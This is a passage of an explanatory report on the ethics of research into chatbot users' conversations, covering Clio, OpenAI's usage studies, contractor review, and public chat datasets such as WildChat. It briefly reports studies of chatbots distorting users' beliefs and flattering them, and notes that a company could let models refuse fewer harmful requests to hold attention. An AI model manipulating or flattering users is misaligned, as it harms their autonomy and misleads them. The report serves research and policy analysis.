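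### Companies, independent researchers and the Facebook experiment

The Common Rule covers research that a federal department or agency conducts, funds or otherwise regulates. It normally does not apply to a company that pays for a study of its own users, or to a person who does research at home. Many universities choose to apply similar standards to all their research. When the government last revised the rule, it considered extending it to clinical trials without federal funding but dropped the proposal, according to UNC Research's *Final (Revised) Common Rule*.

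The best-known example of this gap is a Facebook experiment. For one week in January 2012, the company altered the news feeds of 689,003 users. Some saw fewer of their friends' positive posts and others fewer negative ones, and Facebook measured whether the emotional tone of their own posts changed. The tone changed very slightly, with people who saw fewer positive posts using about one fewer positive word per thousand.

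Kramer, Guillory and Hancock published the results in the journal PNAS in June 2014, and many users were furious that Facebook had tried to influence their moods without telling them. The paper treated users' acceptance of Facebook's data use policy as informed consent. Forbes then reported that the company had added research to that policy only in May 2012, four months after the experiment.

Hancock worked at Cornell University, whose review board had decided it didn't need to review the project because Facebook had run the experiment and Hancock had seen only the results. Each step was defensible under the rules, but together they meant that no independent committee had to approve an experiment on almost 700,000 people.

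PNAS published an expression of concern in July 2014 but did not retract the paper. The journal's policy was to follow the Common Rule, but its editor accepted that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow it when collecting the data. British and Irish data protection regulators questioned the company, and a privacy group complained to the US Federal Trade Commission, but no regulator announced a penalty. That October, Facebook set up an internal review process with reviewers it chose itself.

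The Facebook study was an experiment, unlike research on chats that already exist. If a federally funded university had run it, the researchers would have counted as intervening in people's lives, even if they had removed names afterwards. A provider that alters its chatbot's replies to see how users react is doing what Facebook did. A provider that only analyses old conversations does not intervene, though its users are just as unlikely to know about the research.

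### An independent study of group chats

*The Tool-to-Entity Threshold*, the August 2026 study of an AI agent in group chats, shows what careful researchers can do without a committee. An Australian software company ran the study, although one of the two authors works at the University of Technology Sydney.

The first author had built the agent, Liv, and added it to WhatsApp and Signal groups of friends. Some members were asked individually whether they were comfortable with Liv there, while other groups found that Liv had joined. One mother agreed to Liv's presence and later posted a photograph of her baby. Nobody had told her that the agent would process every message and image, or that its owner could keep them.

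The researchers then repeated this mistake in their own consent procedure. Their interview form did not separately ask for permission to analyse the roughly 16,000 group messages they had. Before submitting the paper, they went back and asked everyone whose messages they wanted to use. All thirteen agreed to the uses that applied to them, which could include analysing messages from after Liv arrived, analysing earlier messages, and quoting particular passages. The mother read the draft paragraphs about her in her own language and could have had them removed.

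This is stricter than the Common Rule would have required for the same messages with the names removed. It was feasible because there were thirteen people and the first author knew them, though knowing him may have made it awkward for them to refuse. He had also built the agent, was a subject of the study, and headed a business selling a version of the agent. The paper discloses all of this. An ethics committee could have asked someone else to request consent.

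### Guidelines, Swedish law and conference checklists

This study followed the Association of Internet Researchers' *Internet Research: Ethical Guidelines 3.0* (2020), which consists largely of questions for researchers to ask at each stage, from design to publication. The guidelines call for more careful consent where people are vulnerable or the material is sensitive. Where a dataset is too large for researchers to ask everyone for consent, they can still ask the few people they want to quote. That would suit chat research well if researchers can reach those people. But the guidelines are voluntary, and nobody checks researchers' answers to the questions.

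Sweden's Ethical Review Act generally requires approval from a national authority for research that uses special category data, even if the people concerned have consented. The Act applies to companies and individuals as well as universities, and deliberately ignoring it can lead to a fine or prison. A Swedish start-up that wanted to research its users' chats about depression would need approval, while a Californian start-up spending its own money would not. Replacing names with codes would help the Swedish company avoid review much less than it would help an American university, because the company could still identify its users.

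Some company staff and independent researchers whom American law on ethics approval doesn't cover still face questions about it when they submit papers to AI conferences. The 2025 checklist of NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, includes a question about whether research with human subjects had approval from an IRB or an equivalent body. Under its guidance on new datasets, authors should discuss whether and how they obtained consent from the people whose material they used. The checklist of the Association for Computational Linguistics has similar questions and one about information that identifies individuals.

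Authors can answer "not applicable" if they believe that chats without names involve no human subjects, so the checklists have the same weakness as the Common Rule. Conference reviewers also see a study only when it is finished, as the editors of PNAS did in 2014. They can refuse to publish it, but by then the researchers have already read the chats.

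## Research by AI companies on their own users' chats

An AI company already has its users' chats on its servers, and American law rarely requires it to get approval from an ethics committee before studying them. Anthropic and OpenAI have published several such studies since 2024, the largest covering tens of millions of exchanges. Neither company asked each user for permission beforehand. The researchers used AI models to read the chats and worked mostly with totals.

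### Anthropic's Clio

In 2024 Anthropic introduced Clio, a tool for finding out what people use Claude for. As Tamkin, McCain and colleagues explain in *Clio* (2024), it turns large numbers of conversations into short descriptions of common uses. Suppose the woman with the depressed sister had asked Claude how to reply. Clio would process her chat in five steps:

1. Claude reads the whole chat and answers a set question about it, such as what the user wanted. The answer is at most two sentences long and should leave out names and places. Hers might be "The user asked how to reply to a relative who is depressed."
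2. A second model converts each answer into a string of numbers that represents its meaning, and an algorithm groups answers with similar numbers.
3. Clio discards groups that contain too few conversations or too few different accounts.
4. Claude reads a sample of the answers in each remaining group and writes a title and a short description, again without private details.
5. Claude checks every description and deletes any group whose description still contains private information.

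An analyst would see a group's title, such as "Advise on supporting relatives with mental illness", and its share of all conversations, but not the woman's chat. Anthropic estimated in 2024 that analyzing 100,000 conversations this way cost about $49, so the method can cover far more chats than people could read.

Tamkin and colleagues tested these protections on 5,000 conversations. A model scored the text at each stage from 1 (could single out a person or small group) to 5 (identifies nobody). They accepted scores of 3 and above, although a text scoring 3 might narrow the possibilities to a few thousand people. About 10% of the raw chats scored 1 or 2. That fell to about 1.5% after the first step, and every final description scored 4 or 5. The scoring model was right on 98% of 1,237 test examples.

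To check Claude's accuracy, human raters read 200 conversations without the account data and judged 96% of its answers correct. Anthropic's safety systems had flagged half of those conversations as potentially harmful.

Anthropic also uses Clio to catch misuse, and in those cases it leaves out steps 3 and 5. A few authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts, and the company has banned accounts it found this way. Users' privacy therefore depends on the settings and access rules Anthropic chooses, as well as on the technique.

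The company has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside teams, from Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluator METR, wrote their own questions for the tool. Each team received results from about 250,000 conversations. Stanford's team found that over half of the conversations it studied involved consequential tasks, defined as those that affect other people or are hard to undo. Anthropic separately analysed about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people using Claude Code, its programming tool.

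### Studies of feelings and autonomy

The same method can measure much more personal things, such as how people feel while using Claude. In the Oxford team's early results, users were more positive in conversations where Claude was warm, and pushed back more where Claude refused or disagreed. Claude inferred these feelings from the text, and nobody asked the users how they felt.

In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues had a model rate 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations for signs that the chatbot might be distorting a user's beliefs, values or actions. They found a severe risk of distorted beliefs in roughly one in 1,300. Users tended to rate conversations with such signs more favourably than other conversations, so people who are losing some of their autonomy in this way may be unlikely to complain about it or to volunteer for a study of it.

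In its earlier work on emotional use, OpenAI ran an automated analysis of nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions and compared features of the conversations with users' answers to surveys, according to MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI MIT research collaboration*. Of the users whose conversations were analyzed, only the survey respondents chose to answer questions about their feelings.

### How People Use ChatGPT

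OpenAI's best-known study of its users is *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a working paper by the company's economists and academic colleagues. It used a random sample of messages sent on consumer plans between May 2024 and June 2025. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* gives the sample size as 1.5 million conversations. The newsletter article *What ChatGPT Users Want* gives it as 1.58 million messages from over 1.1 million conversations, which probably explains the lower figure in other accounts.

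Software first removed identifying details. Language models then sorted the messages by topic, by whether they were for paid work, and by whether the user was asking for something, getting a task done or expressing a feeling. The team checked the models against human judgements on a public collection of chats, so no one on it had to read messages from the sample. The team found that the share of messages unrelated to work had grown from 53% to more than 70%.

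Most chats do not reveal a user's job or education, so the team also linked a smaller sample of users to employment and education data. According to the HBS AI Institute at Harvard Business School, an outside vendor held the linked records, and the researchers could run only queries approved in advance. Chatterji and colleagues call this arrangement a data clean room. It kept individual records away from the researchers, but few ChatGPT users would expect anyone to match their account to their employment history.

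The ChatGPT study's sample left out business accounts, logged-out users and people under 18, as the United Nations University points out in *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. It also left out anyone who had opted out of model training. The researchers inferred users' gender from their names.

Harvard's IRB approved the study, three of whose authors had Harvard affiliations.

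### What users had agreed to

| Research | Whose chats | Permission | Who read them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clio paper (2024) | Users of free and paid consumer accounts | Anthropic's privacy policy | Raters read 200; otherwise only software |
| *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025) | Adults on consumer plans who had not opted out of training | No separate request | Only software |
| Anthropic's pilot, Claude.ai (2026) | Users of free and paid consumer accounts | No separate request | Only software |
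| Anthropic's pilot, Claude Code (2026) | Consumer users who allowed training | The training setting | Only software |

Tamkin and colleagues cite Anthropic's privacy policy, which lets the company analyse "aggregated and anonymized" interactions. That wording fits the output of Clio, Anthropic's tool for analysing usage, better than its input, since Claude has to read the raw chats to produce the totals. Anthropic explains Clio in a help article, *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data*, but people who skip the privacy policy are unlikely to look for the article. OpenAI also cites its own privacy policy when it shares Signals, a newer set of usage statistics.

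OpenAI excluded people who had opted out of training. This gave users a way to avoid the study, but they would have had to guess that a setting about training also covered research. Malki and colleagues found that few users opt out of training. Anthropic describes its Claude Code sample as users who had "opted in" to training, but training is on by default, so some of them may have left the setting unchanged.

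The GDPR requires a legal basis for research on European users' chats, and a privacy policy is not one. A provider would most likely rely on legitimate interest, and would still need an exception for chats about health, even if only software reads them.

### Contractors who read ChatGPT conversations

OpenAI's economists saw no messages, but Cox (2026) reported that hundreds of the company's contractors read real ChatGPT prompts and sometimes whole conversations (*Inside 'Project Lily'*, on the news site 404 Media, 14 September). The contractors rate and criticise the replies, partly to make ChatGPT less flattering and less inclined to present itself as human. Cox had seen internal documents and some of the prompts, which included sensitive personal information.

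The contractors do not see usernames, but Constantin (2026) notes in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* that a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user can appear above the prompt. The summary sometimes shows what the person has used ChatGPT for and where they may live.

OpenAI replied that it tries to remove personal information before the contractors see a chat, but acknowledged that sensitive details can still get through. It also states in its description of the filtering model that the model can miss uncommon identifiers. When 404 Media asked where OpenAI tells users that people may read their chats, the company did not answer, but after publication it pointed to a help page. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human reviewers for chats from users who allow training, and said it removes account identifiers first.

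Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Project Lily* that nobody hacked anything and that human rating is a standard part of training language models. He treats OpenAI's help article as the basis for the practice. Constantin is more critical, arguing from *EDPS v SRB* that OpenAI had to inform users when it collected their chats, whether or not a contractor could identify those users. The practice is still not widely known, although the notice on the help page may carry some legal weight. Someone who works with the prompts told Cox that users would not imagine a contractor analysing their conversations.

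The contractors read chats to improve ChatGPT, so their work is evaluation and product development. If OpenAI counted how often they marked a reply as flattering and published the rate, the same reading would become part of a research project, but users would be no more exposed. Project Lily already exposes users more than *How People Use ChatGPT* did, yet only the economists' study went before an ethics committee. How much permission a company needs should depend more on who can read a chat and what they can see about the user than on whether the company calls the work research.

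### The argument from aggregate analysis

The case for studying chats without consent is that people want privacy to keep others from learning things about them. If only software reads a chat and the published totals identify nobody, the argument goes, no one learns anything about the user, so the user has nothing to consent to. Tamkin and colleagues compare Clio to Google Trends, which shows what people search for without showing who searched.

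This argument is fairly strong for simple counts of topics. The woman and her depressed sister both lose very little when the chat adds one to a total. But the argument doesn't resolve the objection of a user who simply wants a say in what she takes part in.

Letting users opt out of research would often reduce its accuracy only slightly. Suppose 7% of users opted out, and they discussed a topic twice as often as the average user. If the topic's true share of conversations was 10%, the study would report about 9.2%. A study of something rare could be much less accurate if the people affected were the ones who opted out. Researchers therefore have reason to check whether opt-outs would seriously distort a particular study, but they probably wouldn't for most studies of what people use chatbots for.

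The claim that the totals identify nobody also needs evidence. Clio does not offer a formal guarantee such as differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can change a published result. Its developers found such guarantees difficult to apply to written descriptions and relied on tests instead, but tests can miss rare leaks. If a run produces 100 descriptions and none contains private information, the true leak rate could still be as high as 3%, with 95% confidence. A run on a million conversations produces thousands of descriptions, so even a low rate could mean many leaks.

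*CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines how someone could extract private information from the output of systems like Clio. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), the company gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits to try to identify users from its pilot data. They identified nobody, but the wording of one description let them link a group of chats to a popular open-source project. Anthropic now plans to require substantially larger groups. This is better evidence than the 2024 test because outsiders were trying to break the system, but they had only two weeks, and a public dataset stays online much longer.

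Aggregate results can also reveal things about groups. Clio found that conversations in Japanese and Chinese were more likely to discuss elder care, which is harmless. But a finding that speakers of a small language often ask how to evade tax could damage the reputation of all its speakers, including those who have never used Claude. Anthropic does not count patterns among large anonymous groups as privacy harms, and says concerns about groups should be addressed when each study is designed and approved. Individual consent would hardly help, because someone who refused would still belong to the group. An independent reviewer could help if the provider let them block a study.

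### Results that outsiders cannot check

When researchers use Clio, nobody can compare its descriptions with the chats behind them. This protects users but also hides the tool's mistakes. Errors can arise because Claude has to answer the researcher's question about every conversation, even those that contain nothing relevant. In Anthropic's example, a researcher asks about users' attitudes to running, and Claude might decide that someone who asked for book recommendations dislikes running because they prefer to sit still.

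The outside teams in the pilot tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats that they could read. Some questions that worked well on WildChat produced misleading categories on Claude conversations, which are less casual. Anthropic removed all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it strongly suspected that the wording had misled Claude.

Providers also decide which results to publish. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that competition discourages companies from releasing usage data, and Anthropic accepts that company studies often answer the company's own questions. A provider that found its most frequent users becoming dependent on its chatbot would have an obvious motive to withhold the finding. This weakens the case for research without consent, which rests largely on the benefit to the public, because the public benefits much less if it hears only the results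 that suit the company.

### Access for outside researchers

Most researchers cannot run these studies. Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) had to rely on WildChat for *AI Fiction in the Wild*, their study of how people use ChatGPT to write fiction. They note that usually only the companies can see in detail how people use chatbots.

Providers can reply that opening their archives would expose the users whom critics want to protect. Each time a university received raw chats, more people could read them and there would be another copy that could leak. This is a good reason not to hand out the archives, but it does not justify letting only a company's staff choose which questions to research.

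In Anthropic's pilot, outside teams wrote the questions, Anthropic ran the analysis on its own servers, and only the totals left the company. Under the contracts, Anthropic could review the teams' work for user privacy, confidential information, accuracy and material that could help people misuse Claude. Otherwise the teams could publish whatever they found, even if it was inconvenient for Anthropic. Anthropic also released the totals so that others could analyse them. It removed or edited less than 5% of the written categories in each study, mainly those that described how users had got around its safeguards.

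The teams were still not fully independent of Anthropic, which picked groups it already knew, paid for the analysis and had the final say on what data to share. Anthropic also found the programme slow and expensive to run, and has not decided whether it can expand it. An outside body that chose the projects would make the programme more independent without giving anyone else access to the chats.

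The totals would still be hard to verify. A provider could ask a random sample of users whether outside researchers may read a few of their conversations in confidence, and compare Claude's answers with what those researchers found. The users who agreed would not be typical, and people mentioned in their chats would not have consented. Even so, checking a few hundred conversations could reveal a badly worded question before it distorted a study of 250,000.

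Anthropic already asks some users for this kind of separate permission. In Anthropic Interviewer, people choose to answer an AI system's questions, and Anthropic may share their responses with outside researchers, depending on the choices they make during the session. Anthropic may also combine the responses with aggregated summaries of how participants use Claude.

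## Public datasets of real conversations

Most researchers outside the AI companies who want to read real chats use one of a few public datasets. The best known is WildChat, which the outside teams in Anthropic's pilot used to test their questions. Ai2, a non-profit research institute in Seattle, built it by offering people free use of GPT-4 in exchange for their conversations. Anyone can download the dataset, so researchers with no connection to Ai2 now have to justify their studies with an agreement that users clicked in 2023.

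### How a chat gets into WildChat

In April 2023, Ai2 put two chatbots on Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models and datasets. One sent visitors' prompts to GPT-3.5 Turbo and the other to GPT-4, which OpenAI then reserved mostly for paying subscribers. Visitors did not need an account, but they had to consent twice before chatting. According to Gupta and colleagues, the second pop-up was clearer and read, "By clicking OK, I agree that my data may be published or shared."

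Ai2 then used software called Presidio to mask names, email addresses and similar details. It replaced each IP address with a hash, a code calculated from the address. The same address always produces the same code, so a reader can tell that two chats came from one connection without seeing the address. The dataset includes the time of each chat and the user's approximate location. Ai2's lawyers reviewed the data before release.

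The first version contained about a million conversations, from April 2023 to April 2024. Ai2 kept collecting, and the public version now has 3.2 million. Researchers have to request access to a fuller version of about 4.7 million, which also includes conversations that moderation software flagged. Some users have asked Ai2 to remove their chats, and the newest version leaves them out, as Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues (2026) note in *The Garden of Forking Prompts*.

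WildChat's licence, ODC-BY, lets anyone copy, adapt and share the database, even commercially, if they credit the source. The licence covers rights in the database as a whole but not copyright in its individual contents, such as a relative's message that a user pasted in.

The pop-up was a much better request for consent than a privacy policy, because it appeared when people were about to type and mentioned publication, which is probably the most serious thing that could happen to their chats. But access was free and anonymous, and Ai2 warns that the anonymity may have encouraged conversations that people would avoid on services that require registration. *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) adds that some people may have used the service to hide their activity from OpenAI. WildChat therefore probably contains more sensitive material than an ordinary sample of chats.

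### LMSYS-Chat-1M and ShareGPT

*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes a million conversations from a free website where visitors could talk to 25 different models and compare their answers. The team, based mainly at American universities, collected the conversations between April and August 2023 from about 210,000 IP addresses. Visitors had to accept the site's terms of use, which the team counts as consent to release their conversations.

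Zheng and colleagues tried to remove every conversation that contained identifying information. They kept unsafe conversations so that safety researchers could study them. OpenAI's moderation software flagged 54,427 conversations, 863 of them for self-harm.

ShareGPT began as a browser extension that turned a ChatGPT conversation into a web page the user could share. *The ShareLM Collection and Plugin* (2024) reports that the extension collected over 400,000 conversations. About 90,000 of them became a public dataset before ShareGPT closed the interface that let programs fetch them.

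| | WildChat | LMSYS-Chat-1M | ShareGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| What users did | Agreed in two steps, one of which mentioned publication | Accepted the website's terms of use | Clicked a button to share a chat |
| What they got | Free GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | Free use of 25 models | A page to show to others |
| What links one person's chats | Hashed IP address | Nothing in the release | User ID |
| Terms for researchers | ODC-BY, which allows redistribution | Custom licence that forbids redistribution | Copies free to download from Hugging Face |

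Researchers disagree about whether ShareGPT's users consented. *Early ChatGPT User Portrait through the Lens of Data* (2023) argues that people "willingly consented" to the collection of their conversations and user IDs by using the extension. Mireshghallah and colleagues write that ShareGPT lacked user consent, although they analysed 1,000 of its conversations for comparison. The second view seems right, because someone who clicks a button to show friends a funny answer has agreed to let people see it, but has not obviously agreed to have it included in a dataset for training AI models.

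### Free access in exchange for data

On a strict reading of the EDPB's test of free consent, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M both fail, because people could not use the chatbots without agreeing to let their conversations be published.

The two teams can reasonably reply that they ran their chatbots to collect conversations and would otherwise have had little reason to pay for the service. Nobody was entitled to free GPT-4, and people who declined could still use the free version of ChatGPT, so refusing did not leave them worse off, as coercion usually requires. Researchers also pay volunteers for other studies, and a modest payment does not normally invalidate consent.

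The argument that WildChat users could freely refuse is weaker for people with fewer alternatives. Gupta and colleagues suggest that some users may have had low incomes or lived in countries where ChatGPT was banned. For these people, refusing could mean having no comparable chatbot. Most users probably made a free choice in the everyday sense, but a European regulator could reasonably decide that their consent was invalid under the GDPR. A future project could avoid much of this problem by letting people who refuse publication send a limited number of messages.

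Gupta and colleagues also wonder how many WildChat users read or understood the agreement. Lack of understanding is a bigger problem for LMSYS-Chat-1M, because few people read terms of use.

### Uses that nobody foresaw

Kireyev (2026) used both datasets for *RAW*, a study of what people do when a chatbot refuses a request. The same model sometimes refuses a prompt and sometimes answers a nearly identical one, so Kireyev compared how often users sent another message in each case. In seven of the 13 combinations of model and dataset with enough data, refusals significantly lowered the share of users who continued, by about 3 to 17 percentage points.

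Kireyev acknowledges that users agreed to public release but "did not specifically anticipate downstream causal-inference research". He also warns that a company could use the method to keep people chatting by refusing fewer harmful requests. Conversations that people gave to a non-profit could therefore help a company hold their attention.

Other uses are just as hard to guess from a pop-up. ROAST's *ChatGPT Key Phrase Tool*, made by a marketing agency, draws its list of phrases from WildChat. *Eudaimonia* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of whether chatbots encourage unhealthy emotional attachment. The test contains 969 opening messages, 322 of them copied word for word from WildChat users and the rest rewritten. Huang and colleagues ran the messages on 26 models, and they acknowledge that many of the messages disclose loneliness or distress. Their purpose is good, and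 they released no data about the users. But a sentence in which someone once told a chatbot they were lonely may now be part of a standard test for AI models.

One defence of such projects is that WildChat users agreed to publication, which allows more uses than agreeing to a study. A person who publishes a letter in a newspaper accepts that strangers will read it for their own purposes, and cannot object if a historian uses it. If the users understood that their chats would be public, it matters less whether they could have predicted Kireyev's research.

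This defence works well against complaints about a study's topic, but less well when new methods reveal things that no single chat contains. Deshmukh and colleagues used 275,635 prompts from WildChat to study how people revise their requests for stories. They grouped prompts whose openings shared at least half of their three-word sequences. If a group contained several hashed IP addresses, they assumed that one person was using different networks and merged the addresses. This left 2,604 "inferred users" with at least one pair of near-identical prompts.

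Deshmukh and colleagues had to link conversations because 94.2% of the revisions they traced were in a different conversation from the prompt being revised. Linking also exposes much more about a person than one chat would. About 43.5% of the story prompts contained sexual, fetish or body-humour content, and a linked series can show what somebody asked for over weeks or months. The researchers describe the linking as an "additional step" with privacy implications. They did not try to identify anyone, and they paraphrased their examples.

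Gupta and colleagues also merged 12,947 addresses into an estimated 10,082 users. They reprint one user's successive prompts for a story, with the dates. The prompts were already public, but quoting them lets a reader find the original conversation by typing a sentence into WildChat's search tool. A paraphrase would make that much harder.

Neither team asked an ethics committee to review its study. Gupta and colleagues explain that the data were already public, and Deshmukh and colleagues say that the users had no reasonable expectation of privacy. Both explanations fit the American rules, but they depend heavily on the users' original click to consent. Once a dataset is public, each new team can rely on the consent that Ai2 collected, and no committee has to check whether that consent covers the new method.

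### What identifier removal missed

*Trust No Bot* was an early attempt to measure how much personal information remained in WildChat after Presidio had processed it. Mireshghallah and colleagues sampled 5,000 English conversations, taking one per hashed IP address and excluding very short or repeated prompts, and ran a commercial detector from Microsoft's Azure service on them. GPT-4 separately labelled each conversation by task and by sensitive topic. People checked samples of these labels and found that about 89% were right for tasks and 87% for the topics that the team kept.

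The detector found some kind of identifying information in more than 70% of the queries. Most of the detections were names of people or organisations, and names in a story may be invented. The detector also mistook some computer code for web addresses. The 70% figure is therefore not the share of users who could be identified. But the rarer detections, such as email and street addresses, were nearly all correct, and one was a real passport number.

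The team found identifying information in 48% of translation requests and 16% of requests to edit code. People who ask for a translation often paste in a whole document, including its names and addresses. The team dropped a label for quoted emails and messages, which would have helped show how often users paste in other people's words, because GPT-4 was right less than 70% of the time.

Almost 15% of the queries mentioned a sensitive topic that ordinary detectors are not designed to find, such as drug use or sexual preferences. A detector can remove a name from a question about cannabis, but it leaves the question, which could embarrass the person who asked it if somebody recognised them.

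Mireshghallah and colleagues told Ai2 about the sensitive examples before publishing, and Gupta and colleagues report that Ai2 took steps to remove them. Mireshghallah and colleagues' figures therefore describe an early version of WildChat. The current version may have different rates of sensitive content, but removing the known examples does not show that the rest is safe.

### Re-identification with current models

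Small details in a transcript can identify people more easily now than in 2023 because current models can search the web and compare clues. In early 2026, researchers gave models with web access public transcripts from Anthropic Interviewer, in which scientists had described their work anonymously. The models matched several of the scientists to their published papers.

A chat that mentions an unusual project, a job and a small town gives similar clues. The method works best on people who have written or appeared online under their own names. It can also produce a false match, which may harm someone who did not write the chat. Linking a user's conversations makes identification easier, because one may reveal their employer and another their diagnosis.

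Better models also help with removing identifiers. Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) used a language model to check what Presidio had removed from *ShareChat*, their dataset of 142,808 conversations from share links. But better cleaning can't change copies that people have already downloaded, so the risk to people whose chats are in WildChat can grow even if Ai2 never publishes another chat.

### Removing a chat after release

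Suppose a WildChat user realises in 2026 that a conversation from 2023 mentions her employer and her illness. She could check whether the dataset still contains it by searching for a sentence she remembers, but she has no account to prove that the chat is hers. If Ai2 agrees to remove it, people who download the next version will not get it.

People who downloaded an earlier version will still have it. The *Wildchat* page of UMass Unity, a computing cluster run by the University of Massachusetts, lists a copy downloaded on 18 July 2024 from another person's upload rather than from Ai2. Unless someone updates such copies by hand, they keep any chats that Ai2 removed later. A copy can also outlast the original website. *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents* (2026) used a Hugging Face copy of DailyDialog, an older collection of everyday conversations, because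 the official site had gone offline.

Trained models are even harder to correct. Ai2 used WildChat to train WildLlama, which predicts both what users will type and how a chatbot will reply. A Hugging Face user called xiaoqingsun004 trained another model, *Olmo WildChat*, on 10,000 of the conversations. Vicuna, which was trained on conversations from ShareGPT, became the default model on the website where Zheng and colleagues collected their chats.

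Deleting a conversation from a dataset does not change a model already trained on it. One chat usually has very little influence on a model, but models sometimes memorise exact strings such as phone numbers. Retraining the model without the chat would solve the problem but is expensive, and it is difficult to verify that cheaper methods have removed the chat's influence.

Under Article 17 of the GDPR, a controller that has published personal data and has to erase them must take reasonable steps to tell others who are using the data about the erasure request. The publisher of an open dataset may not know who is using it.

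### Ways to limit access

Gated access, which requires researchers to identify themselves and accept conditions before downloading, gives the publisher a list of people to notify. It may also deter casual misuse. But Kireyev lists the fuller version of WildChat as both gated and licensed under ODC-BY, which permits redistribution. Unless the access conditions forbid it, anyone granted access can pass the file to people who were not. The LMSYS-Chat-1M licence prohibits redistribution, though people may not comply.

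A data-use agreement, a contract between the publisher and the researcher's institution, can prohibit attempts to identify users, require researchers to delete withdrawn chats, and specify whether they may link conversations or train models. A university has more to lose from breaking such a contract than an anonymous downloader does. The publisher still has to check compliance, and small projects may find the paperwork too slow.

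Researchers who build on a dataset can also avoid making new copies of the text. Deshmukh and colleagues release their labels with conversation IDs, so other researchers have to fetch the text from the official version of WildChat. If Ai2 has removed a chat, its ID no longer retrieves the text. Respecting withdrawals this way takes little effort, and more projects could adopt it. It depends on the official source staying online, and later researchers may be unable to reproduce a result exactly if some of the chats are gone.

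Kireyev also releases labels and join keys, the codes that match each label to its conversation, but adds an embedding of each user's first message. An embedding is a list of numbers representing the text, and Clio uses embeddings to group similar answers. In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023), Morris and colleagues recovered 92% of short passages exactly from their embeddings. Longer messages are harder to recover, but researchers who want withdrawn chats to disappear should be cautious about publishing embeddings of them.

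Expiry dates would suit chat datasets well, since the risk of identification increases over time and many questions about chatbot use soon become outdated. A publisher could require researchers to delete their copies after five years unless it renewed their access. This works only if the publisher controls access and researchers agree to the terms. An ODC-BY licence lasts as long as the rights it covers, and a publisher can't recall a file after an unknown number of people have downloaded it.

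The best default seems to be sharing whole conversations only with approved researchers who sign an enforceable agreement, and making derived labels open to everyone. This would slow some research and exclude some independent researchers, which matters because open datasets let people without contacts at an AI company check what the companies report. Publishers could reduce this problem by judging applicants on their plans and safeguards instead of their employers.

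### The ChatGPT conversations that Google indexed

WildChat users at least saw a message about publication. The ChatGPT conversations that appeared in Google's results in August 2025 were searchable because users had ticked a box when creating a share link. Ticking it made the chat "discoverable", and smaller text underneath explained that the chat could then appear in web searches. OpenAI soon removed the option because it gave people too many chances to share things by accident.

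Such a chat was public in the sense that anyone could open it. That is largely enough under American research rules, whereas the test in European law is whether the person clearly and deliberately published their own data. The European test is closer to the moral question, because someone who thought that "discoverable" meant easy for a friend to find did not agree to a worldwide audience, unlike someone who read the small print and ticked the box. A researcher cannot tell these two cases apart by looking at the chats.

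Yan and colleagues faced a similar problem on a larger scale with ShareChat. They searched the Internet Archive, which preserves copies of web pages, for share links, then used a program to open each page and record the conversation. The chats date from April 2023 to October 2025 and come from five services, including 102,740 from ChatGPT. The team had approval from an ethics committee and removed identifying details automatically.

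They describe the links as ones that "users chose to share publicly". This is probably true of many, since people often post such links on Reddit or X. But a link's presence in a web archive does not show whether the user posted it on a forum or sent it to one friend who then posted it.

Yan and colleagues also see an advantage in collecting chats afterwards, because people who know that researchers are watching may behave differently. WildChat could therefore give a distorted picture of how people normally use chatbots. This is a fair point, but it weakens the claim of consent, because chats collected afterwards are more natural only to the extent that the people who wrote them did not expect researchers to read them.

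Researchers could get better evidence of what an author wanted by using only links they can trace to the author's own public posts. Even then, they could leave out conversations about health or sex. They could also recheck every link shortly before each release and drop chats whose links no longer work, since an author who deletes a link has probably changed their mind. Rechecking would not protect people who still don't know their chat is public.

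## Data donation by users

In data donation, researchers ask users to request a copy of their own data from a platform and pass it on. Researchers can explain the study first, and they don't have to guess from a share link what the user wanted. Social scientists developed the method for services such as Facebook and YouTube, and several teams have used it to collect whole chatbot histories.

### From request to upload

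European donors can rely on two rights in the GDPR. Under Article 15, the right of access, a company must give people a copy of the personal data it holds about them, normally free and within a month. They don't have to say why they want it, as the Court of Justice confirmed in *FT v DW* (2023), in which a patient wanted his records to bring a claim against his dentist.

Article 20, the right to data portability, lets people receive their data in a machine-readable format and pass them to another controller, such as a university. It covers only data that the person provided and that the company processes on the basis of consent or a contract. A user's prompts clearly qualify, but the chatbot's replies may not. OpenAI's export contains both, so the difference rarely matters to ChatGPT users.

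A typical donation has five steps:

1. The user requests an export and waits for it, sometimes for several days.
2. The user opens the file on the study's website, where a script running in their own browser discards whatever the study does not need.
3. The user looks through the rest and deletes anything they want to keep private.
4. The user reads about the study and consents.
5. The browser uploads the remaining data to the researchers.

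Participants can choose to share only part of their copy of the data, as Carrière, Boeschoten and colleagues (2025) note in *Best practices for studies using digital data donation*. Some studies ask for consent at the start, before participants have seen what the copy contains. *Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data* (2026) presents CANDOR, a system that lets participants choose which platforms, kinds of data and dates to share. CANDOR stores these choices with the files, so researchers can tell whether someone withheld data or never had any.

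### Donating a whole chat history

Donors could more easily control what they shared when exports were mostly lists of clicks. A TikTok watch history contains little more than times and links, so a script can extract it and leave out private messages. Researchers who study chat histories need the text itself, so a script can't leave it out.

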